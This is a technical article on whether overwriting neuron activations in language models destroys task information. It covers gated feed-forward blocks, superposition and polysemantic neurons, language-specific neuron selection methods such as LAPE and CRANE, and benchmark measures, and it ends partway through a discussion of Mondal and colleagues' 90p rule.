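# Does overwriting neuron activations in language models destroy task information? Polysemantic neurons and the evidence from mean and percentile replacement

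## Neurons, overwrites and the claim to be tested

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. It contains hundreds of thousands of neurons, small units that each produce a number, called an activation, for every token. Researchers often overwrite particular neurons to learn what they do. As the model runs, they replace those neurons' activations with a fixed number, whatever the input, and check how much worse the model does.

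A model can do worse on a Hindi reading test after such an overwrite because the neurons held information needed for the test. It can also do worse simply because the fixed value is unusual for the rest of the network to receive. Telling these explanations apart takes some knowledge of where a neuron sits and what its activation does there.

### The feed-forward block

Current language models are transformers, stacks of layers in which a long vector of numbers represents each token. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) describes this vector, called the residual stream, as a running sum that each layer takes as input and adds its output to. A layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward block (or multilayer perceptron, MLP), which works on each position separately. The neurons are in the feed-forward blocks,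 which hold about two thirds of a model's parameters.

Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, describes the original block as two matrices with a non-linear function, ReLU, between them. The first matrix expands the input into a longer hidden vector, from 768 numbers to 3,072 in Shazeer's test model. ReLU sets every negative entry of this vector to zero, and the second matrix maps the result back to the original length. A neuron is one entry of the hidden vector.

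Shazeer then tried blocks with a third matrix. One of them, SwiGLU, is now the usual choice: Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Prox*, list Llama-3, Mistral and Qwen3 among the models that use it. For an input vector x it computes

`output = W_down ( SiLU(W_gate x) * (W_up x) )`

where `*` multiplies two vectors entry by entry. W_gate and W_up each turn x into a hidden vector of the same length. The function SiLU reshapes the first of these, the entries multiply in pairs, and W_down maps the products back to the residual stream. With the parameter count held equal, this block filled in missing text slightly better than the ReLU block. Shazeer had no explanation to offer and credited "divine benevolence".

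The equation looks less opaque for one neuron at a time. Neuron i has its own row in W_gate, its own row in W_up and its own column in W_down. Write g_i for its gate output (after SiLU), u_i for its entry in the W_up branch, and d_i for its column. The block's output is then a plain sum:

`output = g_1 u_1 d_1 + g_2 u_2 d_2 + ...`

Each neuron adds its column to the stream, scaled by the product g_i u_i. To find out how many neurons matter for a given token, Liu and colleagues kept only the 30% with the largest products, choosing them again for each token. Perplexity (an error measure explained below) rose by less than 3% in most of the models they tested. So a typical neuron adds almost nothing on a typical token, and overwriting its activation with a fixed value well away from zero can make it add something on every token.

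### Two places to overwrite a neuron

Researchers can intervene on a gated block at two sites. The gate site is g_i, the output of the gate, and the product site is g_i u_i, the number that scales the column. Studies differ on which one they call a neuron's activation. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, use the gate's output and count a neuron as active when g_i is above zero. *From Neurons to Semantics* (2025) uses the product. Most work on neurons and languages follows Tang and colleagues, so an unqualified "activation" normally means the gate's output.

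The choice of site changes what an overwrite does. Suppose a researcher sets a neuron to 2.4, and u_i is 3 on one token and −1 on the next. At the gate site, the neuron adds 7.2 times its column to the stream on the first token and −2.4 times its column on the second, because u_i still varies with the input. At the product site, it adds 2.4 times its column both times, regardless of the input. Zero is the only replacement value that gives the same result at both sites.

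*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) gives the example of a neuron whose gate row matches "the next word should be a verb", while its W_up row and output column both match the word "review". When a verb is due, the neuron strengthens whatever evidence for or against "review" is already in the residual stream. When no verb is due, the gate is close to zero and the neuron adds little. Replacing the gate activation with a positive constant would remove this condition, so the neuron would strengthen the evidence about "review" whether or not a verb was due. This would destroy only part of the information the neuron carried, but it would also add a constant source of interference.

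The two sites also differ in the range of values they can take. Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya (2017), in *Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning*, define the gate's function as

`SiLU(z) = z σ(z), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))`

For large positive z, σ(z) is nearly 1, so SiLU(z) is nearly z. For very negative z, σ(z) shrinks faster than |z| grows, so SiLU(z) rises back towards zero as z decreases. In between is a shallow dip, which is lowest where the derivative, σ(z)(1 + z(1 − σ(z))), equals zero. This happens when z(1 − σ(z)) = −1, or equivalently when z σ(z) = z + 1. The solution is z ≈ −1.28, so SiLU never falls below about −0.28.

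A gate activation can therefore be very high but never very low, whereas the product can be either. As Gerstner and Schütze point out, a strongly positive gate and a strongly negative u_i give a strongly negative product (3 × −4 = −12). In *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026), about 25% of gate activations were positive, compared with about 50% of products, pooled over neurons and seven languages. A neuron's 10th percentile is therefore just below zero at the gate site, but may be quite different at the product site.

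### The replacement values

To choose a fixed number, researchers usually run the model on a sample of text, record a neuron's activations and summarise them. Take eleven invented gate activations, one per token, sorted from low to high:

−0.27, −0.25, −0.20, −0.15, −0.10, −0.06, −0.04, −0.03, 0.80, 2.40, 4.50

| Replacement value | How to get it from the list | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | the sum, 6.60, divided by 11 | 0.60 |
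| Median | the middle value, sixth of eleven | −0.06 |
| 90th percentile (P90) | the value 90% of the way up the sorted list, here the tenth | 2.40 |
| 10th percentile (P10) | the value 10% of the way up, here the second | −0.25 |
| Zero | no data needed | 0 |

Most of the values in the list sit in the shallow dip and a few lie far above it, as gate activations tend to. This skew pulls the mean up to 0.60, a value that none of the eleven tokens produced. It also means that P90 and P10 can move the neuron by very different amounts. The displacement is the distance between the replacement and the value the neuron would have had. On the token with activation −0.06, the displacement is 2.46 for P90 and only 0.19 for P10. On the token with activation 4.50, P10 has the larger displacement, at 4.75 compared with 2.10 for P90.

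All five replacements turn eleven different activations into a single number, so the neuron's gate no longer distinguishes between the tokens. If the damage came only from that loss of variation, the choice of number should matter little, so a strong dependence on the number would mean that something else also contributes.

### Measuring the damage

XNLI tests inference between sentences. The model gets a premise and a hypothesis and has to decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, the premise "You don't have to stay there" entails "You can leave". Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2018) had crowdworkers write one hypothesis of each kind for every premise in English. Professionals then translated the 7,500 pairs into fourteen other languages, including Hindi, Urdu and Swahili.

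XNLI is scored by accuracy, the share of correct answers. With three equally common answers, guessing earns about 33%, so a fall from 60% to 50% removes more than a third of what the model had above chance. Belebele, a reading test with four options, has a chance level of 25%. In the 2026 study of gate and product sites, overwriting language-specific neurons in Llama-3.1-8B lowered Belebele accuracy in the language concerned by 4.94 points on average. The model had scored 47.0% before the overwrite, so it lost 22% of its margin above chance.

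A score above chance on XNLI does not prove that a model compared the two sentences, either. In every language, a translation of "no", "not" or "never" is among the two words that best predict the answer "contradiction". Conneau and colleagues accepted that a simple classifier might use such cues to score about 53% after seeing only one sentence of each pair. An overwrite could therefore lower a model's score just by disturbing how it handles negation words, without affecting its ability to compare sentences.

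XQuAD tests whether a model can find the answer to a question in a passage. *On the Cross-lingual Transferability of Monolingual Representations* (2019) introduced it, with 240 paragraphs and 1,190 question-answer pairs from the English test SQuAD, along with professional translations into ten languages, including Hindi. There are no answer options to guess from, so a model that can no longer follow the passage scores close to zero.

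*SQuAD* (2016) defines the two standard measures for such answers. Exact match is the percentage of answers identical to a reference answer, ignoring punctuation and articles. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines it as twice the number of shared tokens, divided by the total number of tokens in the model's answer and the reference. In an example from SQuAD, one person answered "monsoon trough" and another "movement of the monsoon trough". If the shorter phrase is the reference, the longer one scores zero on exact match. Without the article it has four words, two of them shared, so its F1 is 2 × 2 / (4 + 2), or 0.67. Because of differences like this, even humans scored only 77.0% on exact match, against 86.8% on F1. A model that only becomes wordier after an overwrite will therefore lose on both measures, and more on exact match.

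Some studies measure how well the model predicts ordinary text instead of how well it performs tasks. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over the text. Perplexity is e raised to that average. A model that gives the right token a probability of 0.5 and then 0.25 has per-token values of 0.69 and 1.39, which average to an NLL of 1.04 and give a perplexity of about 2.8. Higher values of either measure mean worse predictions. Tang and colleagues set about 1% of a model's neurons to zero and reported the rise in perplexity in each language.

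These measures can detect damage that accuracy misses. Suppose an overwrite cuts the probability of the correct XNLI answer from 0.6 to 0.4, while the other two answers stay below 0.4. NLL on the correct answer rises by 0.41, but accuracy does not change. However, a rise in NLL on Hindi Wikipedia text may reflect worse spelling or word choice and have little to do with inference.

### What Mondal and colleagues claim

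In *Language-Specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, a paper for a workshop on negative results, Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025) overwrote neurons they had selected for their link to one language, and task scores often fell. Their explanation is that the neurons are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated features (properties of the input that the model represents and uses, such as "this text is Hindi" or "this sentence is negated"). On this account, overwriting such a neuron with a fixed value removes information the task needs, along with any information about the language.

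That explanation answers three questions at once, and the answers can come apart.

Superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, gives a general reason to expect the chosen neurons to carry several features. But the usual ways of choosing language-specific neurons compare activations across languages, so a neuron can be chosen whether or not it also responds to negation. Gurnee and colleagues add that whether a neuron carries several features depends partly on what one counts as a single feature.

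An overwrite may not remove the features that a task needs. For example, if a dozen other neurons also respond to negation, the model could lose one and still get the inference right. At the gate site, part of the neuron's variation also survives the overwrite through u_i.

A lower score does not necessarily show that overwriting destroyed task information. In one example, Tang and colleagues set the neurons for Simplified Chinese to zero in the largest LLaMA-2 model and asked it, in Simplified Chinese, to describe standing on the summit of Everest. The model replied in Traditional characters mixed with English, some of it in the middle of a name, but it still described a climber excited to be on the summit. The reply would have failed a strict comparison with a reference answer in Simplified Chinese.

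## Why one neuron can carry several features

Mondal and colleagues attribute lower scores to polysemantic neurons, citing *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), which offers a theory of why such neurons exist and tests it on networks small enough to inspect completely. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) describes one such neuron in GPT-2 Medium, an early language model. The neuron reacts strongly to commas in lists, to adjectives such as "small", "lame" and "tired", and to prepositions such as "of" and "by".

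A layer with m neurons produces m numbers for each token, which are the coordinates of a point in m-dimensional space. In the theory, each feature is a direction in this space. When a feature is present, it shifts the point along its direction, and shifts from several features add up. A later layer can read a feature by measuring how far the point lies along that feature's direction. Each neuron is one axis of the space, so a feature whose direction runs along an axis needs only one neuron.

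A space of m dimensions has room for only m directions at right angles to each other. If a network represents more than m features, some of their directions have to overlap.

### A network that packs features together

Elhage and colleagues trained a network to squeeze n feature values into m dimensions and then recover them, with n larger than m:

`h = W x`

`x' = ReLU(W^T h + b) = ReLU(W^T W x + b)`

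Here x lists the n feature values, and h is a compressed version of x with m entries. Column i of W, written W_i, is the direction of feature i. Multiplying h by W^T measures how far h lies along each direction, b is a learned bias, and ReLU sets negative results to zero. The entries of x' are the readouts, one per feature. Training minimises the squared error between x and x', with each feature's error weighted by its importance, I_i. In the artificial data, each feature is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1.

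*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, uses a simple case with two features and one dimension to show why sparsity matters. Each feature is either 0 or 1. The network could keep one and ignore the other, or it could give them opposite directions, so that h = x_1 − x_2, and read out feature 1 as ReLU(h) and feature 2 as ReLU(−h). These readouts are correct unless both features are present, in which case the features cancel out and the network misses both. If each feature is present with probability p, independently of the other, ignoring one gives an expected squared error of p, while sharing the dimension gives 2p². Sharing is therefore better whenever p is below one half. At p = 0.1, for example, the error is 0.02 with sharing and 0.1 without it.

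Elhage and colleagues use the word interference for what a readout picks up from other features with overlapping directions. In a version of the network without ReLU, the loss behaves like

`Σ_i I_i (1 − |W_i|²)² + Σ_(i≠j) I_j (W_i · W_j)²`

The left-hand sum shrinks as the network represents more features, and the right-hand sum grows as their directions overlap. Without ReLU, representing more than m features never reduces the total. With ReLU, some overlap is harmless when only one feature is present. If two features' directions are more than 90° apart, the absent feature's readout is negative and ReLU sets it to zero, so the overlap causes no error unless both features are present. With a negative bias, ReLU also zeroes the readouts caused by small positive overlaps.

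The trained networks had two dimensions in which to represent five features of decreasing importance. When the features were always present, the networks kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity, they kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% sparsity, they kept all five in a pentagon.

Features interfere a lot when they share only two dimensions. Interference can be much milder in wide layers. According to a bound that Shi and colleagues review, 100,000 directions in 10,000 dimensions can have a typical overlap of only about 0.01, where 1 means identical directions. Real layers also contain features that vary in frequency and occur together in complicated ways, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far their findings apply to such layers.

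### Which neurons become polysemantic

The network above has no real neurons. Replacing W with OW, where O is any rotation, changes the entries of h but not the readouts, because (OW)^T(OW) = W^T W. So nothing in the network makes the features line up with individual entries of h.

In a feed-forward block, by contrast, the non-linear function acts on each entry separately, which makes features more likely to line up with neurons. Elhage and colleagues say such a layer has a privileged basis. To imitate one, they also applied ReLU to the hidden layer, so that h = ReLU(Wx). They used ten features and five neurons, with each feature three quarters as important as the one before. For each level of sparsity, they trained 1,000 networks and kept the best.

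| Chance that a feature is present | Neurons with one feature | Shared neurons | Features represented |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 0.5 or more | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| about 0.2 to 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 0.15 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| 0.12 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| 0.05 to 0.08 | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| 0.04 or less | 0 | 5 | 10 |

In the second row, the three most important features each have their own neuron, and the next three share the other two neurons. In the last row, every feature corresponds to a pair of neurons, and five neurons make ten pairs.

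A weakness of this experiment, as Elhage and colleagues point out, is that the hidden ReLU doesn't help with the task, and the network bypasses it where possible. They therefore also trained networks to compute absolute values, which requires the ReLU. The networks trained on sparse features again used the same neuron for several features.

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, explain sharing as the result of a limited budget. They define the capacity of feature i as

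`C_i = (W_i · W_i)² / Σ_j (W_i · W_j)²`

where the sum includes i itself. Capacity is 1 for a feature whose direction overlaps with no other, 1/2 for each of two opposite features of equal length, and 0 for a feature the network ignores. The capacities in a layer cannot add up to more than its number of dimensions. To minimise the loss, capacity has to go wherever it reduces the loss most. A feature gets a whole dimension if extra capacity would still be worth more than the going rate when it is nearly full. It gets nothing if even the first bit of capacity is worth less than the going rate. The features in between share.

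For a simple network with squared activations, Scherlis and colleagues solved the problem exactly. A feature of importance v_i shares a dimension when

`2λ / (k − 1) < v_i < λ`

where λ is the going rate and k is the kurtosis of the features, which is high when most values are near zero and a few are large. Sparse features have high kurtosis. At k = 3, the value for a normal distribution, the range is empty, so every feature gets a whole dimension or nothing. At k = 11, features share if their importance is between a fifth of λ and λ. A sufficiently important feature never has to share. With six features and three dimensions, one that is 2.5 times as important as each of the others gets a dimension to itself however sparse the data.

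Both accounts therefore predict that polysemantic neurons mostly carry features that are rare or only slightly useful. The feature "this text is Hindi" may not be one of these, because within a Hindi text it applies to almost every token and affects nearly every prediction. Gurnee and colleagues looked for dedicated neurons among language features because they expected such features to be important enough to have their own neurons. There is less reason to expect a dedicated neuron for a language that is scarce in the training data, such as Urdu.

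### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

A layer can have polysemantic neurons even when it has a dimension for every feature. Shi and colleagues start with two features in two neurons, each feature on its own axis, and rotate both directions by 45°. The neurons then hold

`h_1 = (x_1 − x_2) / √2`

`h_2 = (x_1 + x_2) / √2`

Each neuron now responds to both features. The feature directions are still at right angles, so they do not interfere, and a later layer can recover both values exactly as x_1 = (h_1 + h_2)/√2 and x_2 = (h_2 − h_1)/√2. The neurons are polysemantic only because the feature directions do not line up with the neuron axes.

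Overwriting still does damage here. Setting h_1 to 0 makes both formulas give (x_1 + x_2)/2, so the layer still carries the sum of the two features but no longer the difference between them. Therefore, if overwriting a neuron damages several features, this isn't evidence that the layer is in superposition.

Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024) show in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* that chance can also produce polysemantic neurons, even when a network has more than enough neurons to give each feature its own. The weights are random before training, so chance determines which neuron responds most to each feature. Training tends to strengthen that response, so if two features start on the same neuron, it can end up representing both. With 256 features and 256 neurons, there are 32,640 pairs of features, and each pair has a 1 in 256 chance of starting on the same neuron, so about 128 pairs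 do. With 4,096 neurons, about eight pairs still do. Training separates some of these pairs, but noise, or a penalty that favours few active neurons, can keep others together.

Other neurons may only look polysemantic. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) find in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* that many neurons that activate for both savings banks and river banks are responding to the word "bank" itself. Shi and colleagues note that nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model.

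Polysemanticity is a property of a single neuron, while superposition is a property of a whole layer. In a distributed representation, several neurons carry one feature. A layer in superposition must have some polysemantic neurons because it has fewer neurons than features, but a layer can also have polysemantic neurons without superposition.

| Layer | Polysemantic neurons | Distributed features | Superposition |
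|---|---|---|---|
| One feature on two neurons that respond to nothing else | no | yes | no |
| Two features on one neuron, with other neurons unused | yes | no | no |
| Two features rotated by 45° across two neurons | yes | yes | no |
| Two opposite features in a layer with one neuron | yes | no | yes |
| Three features 120° apart in two neurons | yes | yes | yes |

### Overwriting a neuron that carries three features

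The last layer in the table, another example from Shi and colleagues, is small enough to calculate what an overwrite does. Give the three features these directions, where the first number is neuron 1 and the second is neuron 2:

`w_1 = (1, 0)`

`w_2 = (−0.5, 0.87)`

`w_3 = (−0.5, −0.87)`

The readout for feature i is ReLU(w_i · h), where h holds the activations of the two neurons. Suppose only feature 2 is present, with strength 1, so that h = (−0.5, 0.87), where 0.87 is √3/2 rounded. The readout for feature 2 is then 0.25 + 0.75 = 1. For each of the other two features, w_i · h is −0.5, which ReLU turns into 0. The same happens for features 1 and 3, so the layer recovers three features exactly from two neurons, provided that only one is present at a time.

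Neuron 1 responds to all three features. Its activation is 1 for feature 1 and −0.5 for each of the others, so if the features are equally common its mean is 0. The mean of neuron 2 is also 0. This is what happens to the three readouts when a researcher overwrites either neuron with its mean:

| Feature present | No overwrite | Neuron 1 overwritten | Neuron 2 overwritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
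| Feature 2 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0.75, 0 | 0, 0.25, 0.25 |
| Feature 3 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0.75 | 0, 0.25, 0.25 |

Overwriting neuron 1 lowers the readout for feature 1 from 1 to 0, the same value as when no feature is present. The readouts for features 2 and 3 fall only from 1 to 0.75, and a later layer could still easily tell the two apart. The layer therefore loses only one of the three features that neuron 1 carried.

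Neuron 2 carries only two features, but overwriting it does more harm to both. Each feature's readout falls to 0.25, and the readouts are the same whichever feature is present. A task that depends on telling feature 2 from feature 3 would still work without neuron 1 but would fail without neuron 2, even though neuron 1 is more polysemantic.

What matters is how much of a feature's direction lies on the overwritten neurons. When one feature is present with strength 1, its direction has length 1 and the replacement value is 0, its readout becomes

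`1 − (the sum of its squared entries on the overwritten neurons)`

Overwriting neuron 1 with 0 leaves feature 2's readout at 1 − 0.5² = 0.75, and overwriting neuron 2 with 0 leaves it at 1 − 0.87², or about 0.25. The formula does not depend on how many other features the neuron carries. If a feature is spread evenly over 10,000 neurons, overwriting 100 of them with 0 leaves its readout at 0.99, but if it lies entirely on those 100, its readout falls to 0.

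When features occur together, overwriting a neuron can make one of them easier to read. If features 1 and 2 are both present, interference keeps both readouts at 0.5 before any overwrite. Overwriting neuron 1 lowers the readout for feature 1 to 0 but raises the one for feature 2 to 0.75, because it removes the interference from feature 1.

This example is simplified in two other ways. First, Neuron 1 takes clearly negative values, which is possible at the product site but not at the gate site. Second, its mean is 0, whereas a nonzero replacement value would also add a constant to every readout, whichever feature was present.

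### From a polysemantic neuron to a lower score

Mondal and colleagues call their explanation a hypothesis in the introduction, state it as fact in the analysis, and call it likely in the conclusion. Even if the chosen neurons carry other features, the explanation holds only if the task needs at least one of those features and the remaining neurons carry too little of that feature to make up for the loss. Superposition theory doesn't establish either condition, and in some respects it makes both less likely.

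A task may not need the other features that a shared neuron carries. When Elhage and colleagues trained networks on features that never occur together, the networks tended to put them in opposite directions along a shared dimension. Features that always occur together ended up at right angles where there was room. Any feature that helps with a Hindi inference test has to be present in Hindi text. The features that would interfere least with "this text is Hindi" are absent from Hindi text, such as "this text is Finnish" or "this is a line of Python". Overwriting a neuron shared in this way would remove information about Finnish or Python, which a Hindi test never uses. This is only a weak prediction about language models, since these networks had no privileged basis, and sharing that arises by chance need not follow the pattern.

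The remaining neurons may also carry enough of the feature. In a language model, Gurnee and colleagues found three polysemantic neurons that all respond to the phrase "social security". Each also responds to many other things, but the sum of their activations separates the phrase almost perfectly from everything else they checked. Shi and colleagues describe a more thoroughly mapped network, which Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained to compute 100 features with 50 neurons. Each feature used 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. Overwriting one of these heavily polysemantic neurons would therefore leave about five-sixths of the neurons behind any one feature unchanged.

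Experiments on language-specific neurons overwrite many neurons at once, which weakens this protection. If someone overwrote 5 of the 50 neurons at random, a feature with six neurons would have about a 51% chance of losing none of them and less than a 1% chance of losing three or more. But researchers do not choose language-specific neurons at random. If most of a feature's neurons respond differently to Hindi than to other languages, the selection may include nearly all of them, and overwriting them would destroy the feature even though it was distributed. Whether that happens depends on which neurons the method selects, which we cannot determine from the theory.

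So a model can lose a polysemantic neuron without doing worse at the task. A neuron that carries only one feature can still be essential if the task needs that feature and few other neurons carry it. In the three-feature example, feature 1 would be just as vulnerable if neuron 1 responded only to that feature.

The most obvious information that a language-specific neuron could carry is which language the text is in. A model may need this information to process a Hindi premise and hypothesis, for instance because Marathi uses the same script and some of the same words with different meanings. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that neurons for a language or a programming language help resolve this kind of ambiguity. One of their neurons responds to the word "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages. If a Hindi neuron works similarly, overwriting it could lower an XNLI score without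 affecting any feature for negation or inference. The model would have lost information that the task needs, but not because the neuron was polysemantic.

Gurnee and colleagues also measured how the loss changes when one such neuron is set to zero. In a model with 70 million parameters, zeroing a single neuron that seemed to respond only to French raised the loss on French text by 8% on average. In a model with 6.9 billion parameters, which has over forty times as many neurons, zeroing one raised it by only 0.2%. They add that they cannot prove such neurons respond to only one feature, since a sufficiently rare second feature would not show up in a random sample of text.

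## Choosing the neurons and checking what else they carry

An overwrite can destroy a feature only if it covers most of the neurons that carry that feature, so the result depends heavily on how researchers choose the neurons. Some methods for finding language-specific neurons compare how often a neuron is active in each language. Others measure how well a neuron's activation indicates the language, or how much the neuron contributes to the model's output.

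### Language activation probability entropy

The best-known rule is language activation probability entropy (LAPE), from Tang and colleagues. They ran each model on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text per language. For each neuron, they recorded p_k, the share of tokens in language k on which the gate's output was above zero. Dividing each p_k by the sum over all languages gives shares q_k that add up to 1. The score is the entropy of these shares:

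`LAPE = −(q_1 ln q_1 + q_2 ln q_2 + ...)`

Here is the calculation for two invented neurons and three languages:

| | Hindi | English | French | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A: p_k | 0.72 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.80 |
| q_k | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 |
| −q_k ln q_k | 0.095 | 0.150 | 0.150 | **0.39** |
| Neuron B: p_k | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 1.50 |
| q_k | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 1 |
| −q_k ln q_k | 0.367 | 0.366 | 0.352 | **1.09** |

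With three languages, LAPE ranges from 0, for a neuron that is positive in only one language, to ln 3 (about 1.10), for a neuron that is positive equally often in all three. Neuron A is therefore a good candidate for a Hindi neuron, while neuron B's LAPE is close to the maximum.

Because the shares always add up to 1, a neuron that was positive a hundred times less often than neuron A in every language would also score 0.39. To exclude such neurons, Tang and colleagues set a threshold at the 95th percentile of all activation probabilities. In the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model, this threshold was 0.515, so a neuron had to be positive on more than half of the tokens in at least one language. They selected the 1% of neurons with the lowest scores. *Language Arithmetics* (2025) applies a similar filter and varies the percentage selected from 1% to 5%.

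In the 70-billion-parameter model, this selected about 23,000 of 2.29 million neurons. The counts for individual languages range from 836 for English to 6,154 for Spanish. They add up to 34,527, so each selected neuron counts towards about one and a half languages on average. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) points out that a neuron shared by several languages still counts as specific to them if its LAPE is low enough.

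The selected neurons cluster near the first and last layers of this model. The second layer has about 7,000 and the last four layers have over 1,000 each, but layers 5 to 47 have about 100 each. Tang and colleagues suggest that the first layers convert each language into a common representation and the last layers convert the result back into words. If so, LAPE mostly selects neurons for reading and writing a language, and few that compare a premise with a hypothesis. Overwriting the selected neurons could still lower an XNLI score, because the layers that make the comparison would receive a garbled premise.

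The selected neurons are distributed differently in other models. In the 7-billion-parameter version of BLOOM, which was trained on a more even mix of languages, almost none are in the first half of the layers and about 90% are in the last five. *Language Arithmetics* also finds them mainly in the deeper layers of Llama 3.1 and Mistral Nemo, the two models that Mondal and colleagues used.

A neuron's LAPE score depends on which languages researchers compare. Suppose neuron A is also positive on 72% of Marathi tokens. Adding Marathi to the comparison would raise its score from 0.39 to 0.90, although the neuron has not changed. Mondal and colleagues used a set of seven languages that includes Vietnamese and Chinese, and a set of ten that includes Hindi, Urdu, Marathi and other Indian languages. The maximum score in the set of ten is 2.30. A neuron that is positive equally often in Hindi and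 Marathi, but never in the others, scores only 0.69, so it could easily qualify as a Hindi neuron.

Such a neuron might respond to the Devanagari script, which Hindi and Marathi share, rather than to Hindi grammar or vocabulary. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026), which also uses LAPE, states its main conclusion in its title and calls the selected neurons "language-associated". Tang and colleagues found a similar overlap between Chinese and Japanese, which share about 25% of their selected neurons, and attributed it to the languages' shared characters.

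Shared neurons may also explain some of the damage to other languages. When Tang and colleagues set the French neurons to zero, GPT-4's average rating of the model's answers in Spanish fell from 3.51 to 2.29 out of 10. Zeroing the Spanish neurons instead lowered it only slightly more, to 2.01, while zeroing random neurons lowered it to 3.35. So the French neurons carry something that the model needs for Spanish, but this could be vocabulary or grammar common to both languages rather than an unrelated feature.

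### Ranking by average precision

Kojima, Okimura and colleagues (2024), in *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*, treated each neuron as a language detector. They collected 500 texts in each of six languages and averaged each neuron's activation over the tokens of each text. For each neuron, they then sorted all 3,000 texts by this average, from highest to lowest, and measured how close to the top the target-language texts ranked.

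Their measure is average precision. For each text in the target language, they find the share of texts in that language from the top of the sorted list down to and including that text, then average these shares. Suppose German is the target and a neuron puts five texts in this order: German, French, German, English, English. The shares at the two German texts are 1/1 and 2/3, so the average precision is 0.83. A perfect detector scores 1. In the full experiment, one text in six is in the target language, so a neuron that is no use as a detector scores about 0.17.

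For each language, Kojima and colleagues selected the 1,000 neurons with the highest average precision and the 1,000 with the lowest. The lowest group for German, for example, also identifies the language, because its neurons are less active on German than on the other languages. Selection by LAPE, which favors low scores, would usually exclude these neurons. A neuron that is never positive on German but is positive equally often on the other five languages has a LAPE of 1.61, close to the maximum of 1.79.

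Most of the neurons in both groups are in the first and last few layers, and no two languages share more than 5% of their neurons. In XGLM-564M, a small multilingual model, pairs of languages share between 21 and 93 of their 2,000 neurons. Two random selections of this size would share about 18, so most of these overlaps, though small, are larger than expected by chance.

Kojima and colleagues use a broader definition of "neuron" than the one used so far. They count 1,359,872 neurons in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, whereas Tang and colleagues count about 352,000 in the same model. The larger number equals the total number of outputs of the four attention matrices, W_gate, W_up and W_down. Overwriting neurons selected from this larger set could therefore disturb attention directly, as well as the feed-forward blocks.

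### Choosing neurons by their effect on the output

A neuron can be active on text in a language but have little effect on the model's output. *CRANE* (Le and Li, 2026) therefore works backwards from the output, using layer-wise relevance propagation. This method divides an output score among the neurons that contributed to it, keeping the total the same at each layer. Each neuron receives a relevance value for each text.

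Le and Li then calculate the kurtosis of each neuron's relevance values in each language and standardise it within each layer. They select a neuron for Vietnamese, for example, if its kurtosis is high in Vietnamese and low in the other languages. High kurtosis means a few values are unusually large, so this rule tends to select neurons that matter a lot for a few Vietnamese texts, which could share a topic or a construction. LAPE's threshold, by contrast, tends to select neurons that are active throughout a language. Le and Li do not report how many neurons their rule selects or which layers they are in.

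They tested the selection by setting the neurons to zero in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 and running a multiple-choice test in each of three languages. For comparison, they did the same with equal numbers of LAPE neurons and random neurons. The scores are percentages of correct answers:

| Neurons set to zero | English (MMLU) | Chinese (C-Eval) | Vietnamese (Belebele) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 34.7 | 37.2 |
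| Vietnamese, by LAPE | 45.5 | 33.8 | 38.3 |
| Vietnamese, by CRANE | 35.2 | 28.2 | 22.3 |
| Random, same number | 44.9 | 32.7 | 36.0 |
| Chinese, by LAPE | 45.9 | 34.1 | 37.8 |
| Chinese, by CRANE | 43.7 | 33.1 | 33.4 |
| Random, same number | 43.8 | 31.7 | 36.0 |

Le and Li conclude that the neurons they identified are selective for a language but not exclusive to it. All three tests have four answer options, so guessing earns 25%. Without the Vietnamese neurons that CRANE selected, the model did no better than guessing in Vietnamese. But it also lost about half of its margin above chance in English and about two thirds in Chinese, so these neurons contribute to those languages too.

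The Chinese selection was less successful. It lowered the Chinese score by 1.6 points, compared with 3.0 points for random neurons, and did more damage in Vietnamese than in Chinese. Le and Li calculate a selectivity score, which is high when the damage is large in the target language and small in other languages. The Chinese neurons scored 0.08, below the 0.15 for random neurons.

Zeroing the LAPE neurons had almost no effect on these tests, even compared with zeroing random neurons. This is compatible with the damage that Tang and colleagues found, because they measured perplexity and the quality of written answers, which depend more on producing the right words in the right language. But it counts against the idea that LAPE neurons generally carry a lot of information that comprehension tasks need. If they did, zeroing them should have lowered the scores.

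### The activation probability 90p rule

Mondal and colleagues used LAPE and their own rule, activation probability 90p. As printed, the rule scores a neuron in each language by how often its activation exceeds its 90th percentile for that language. By definition, this happens on about 10% of tokens, so every neuron would score about 0.10 in every language, and a ranking by this score would reflect little more than sampling noise.

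They presumably computed something else, and their appendix is compatible with at least two possibilities.

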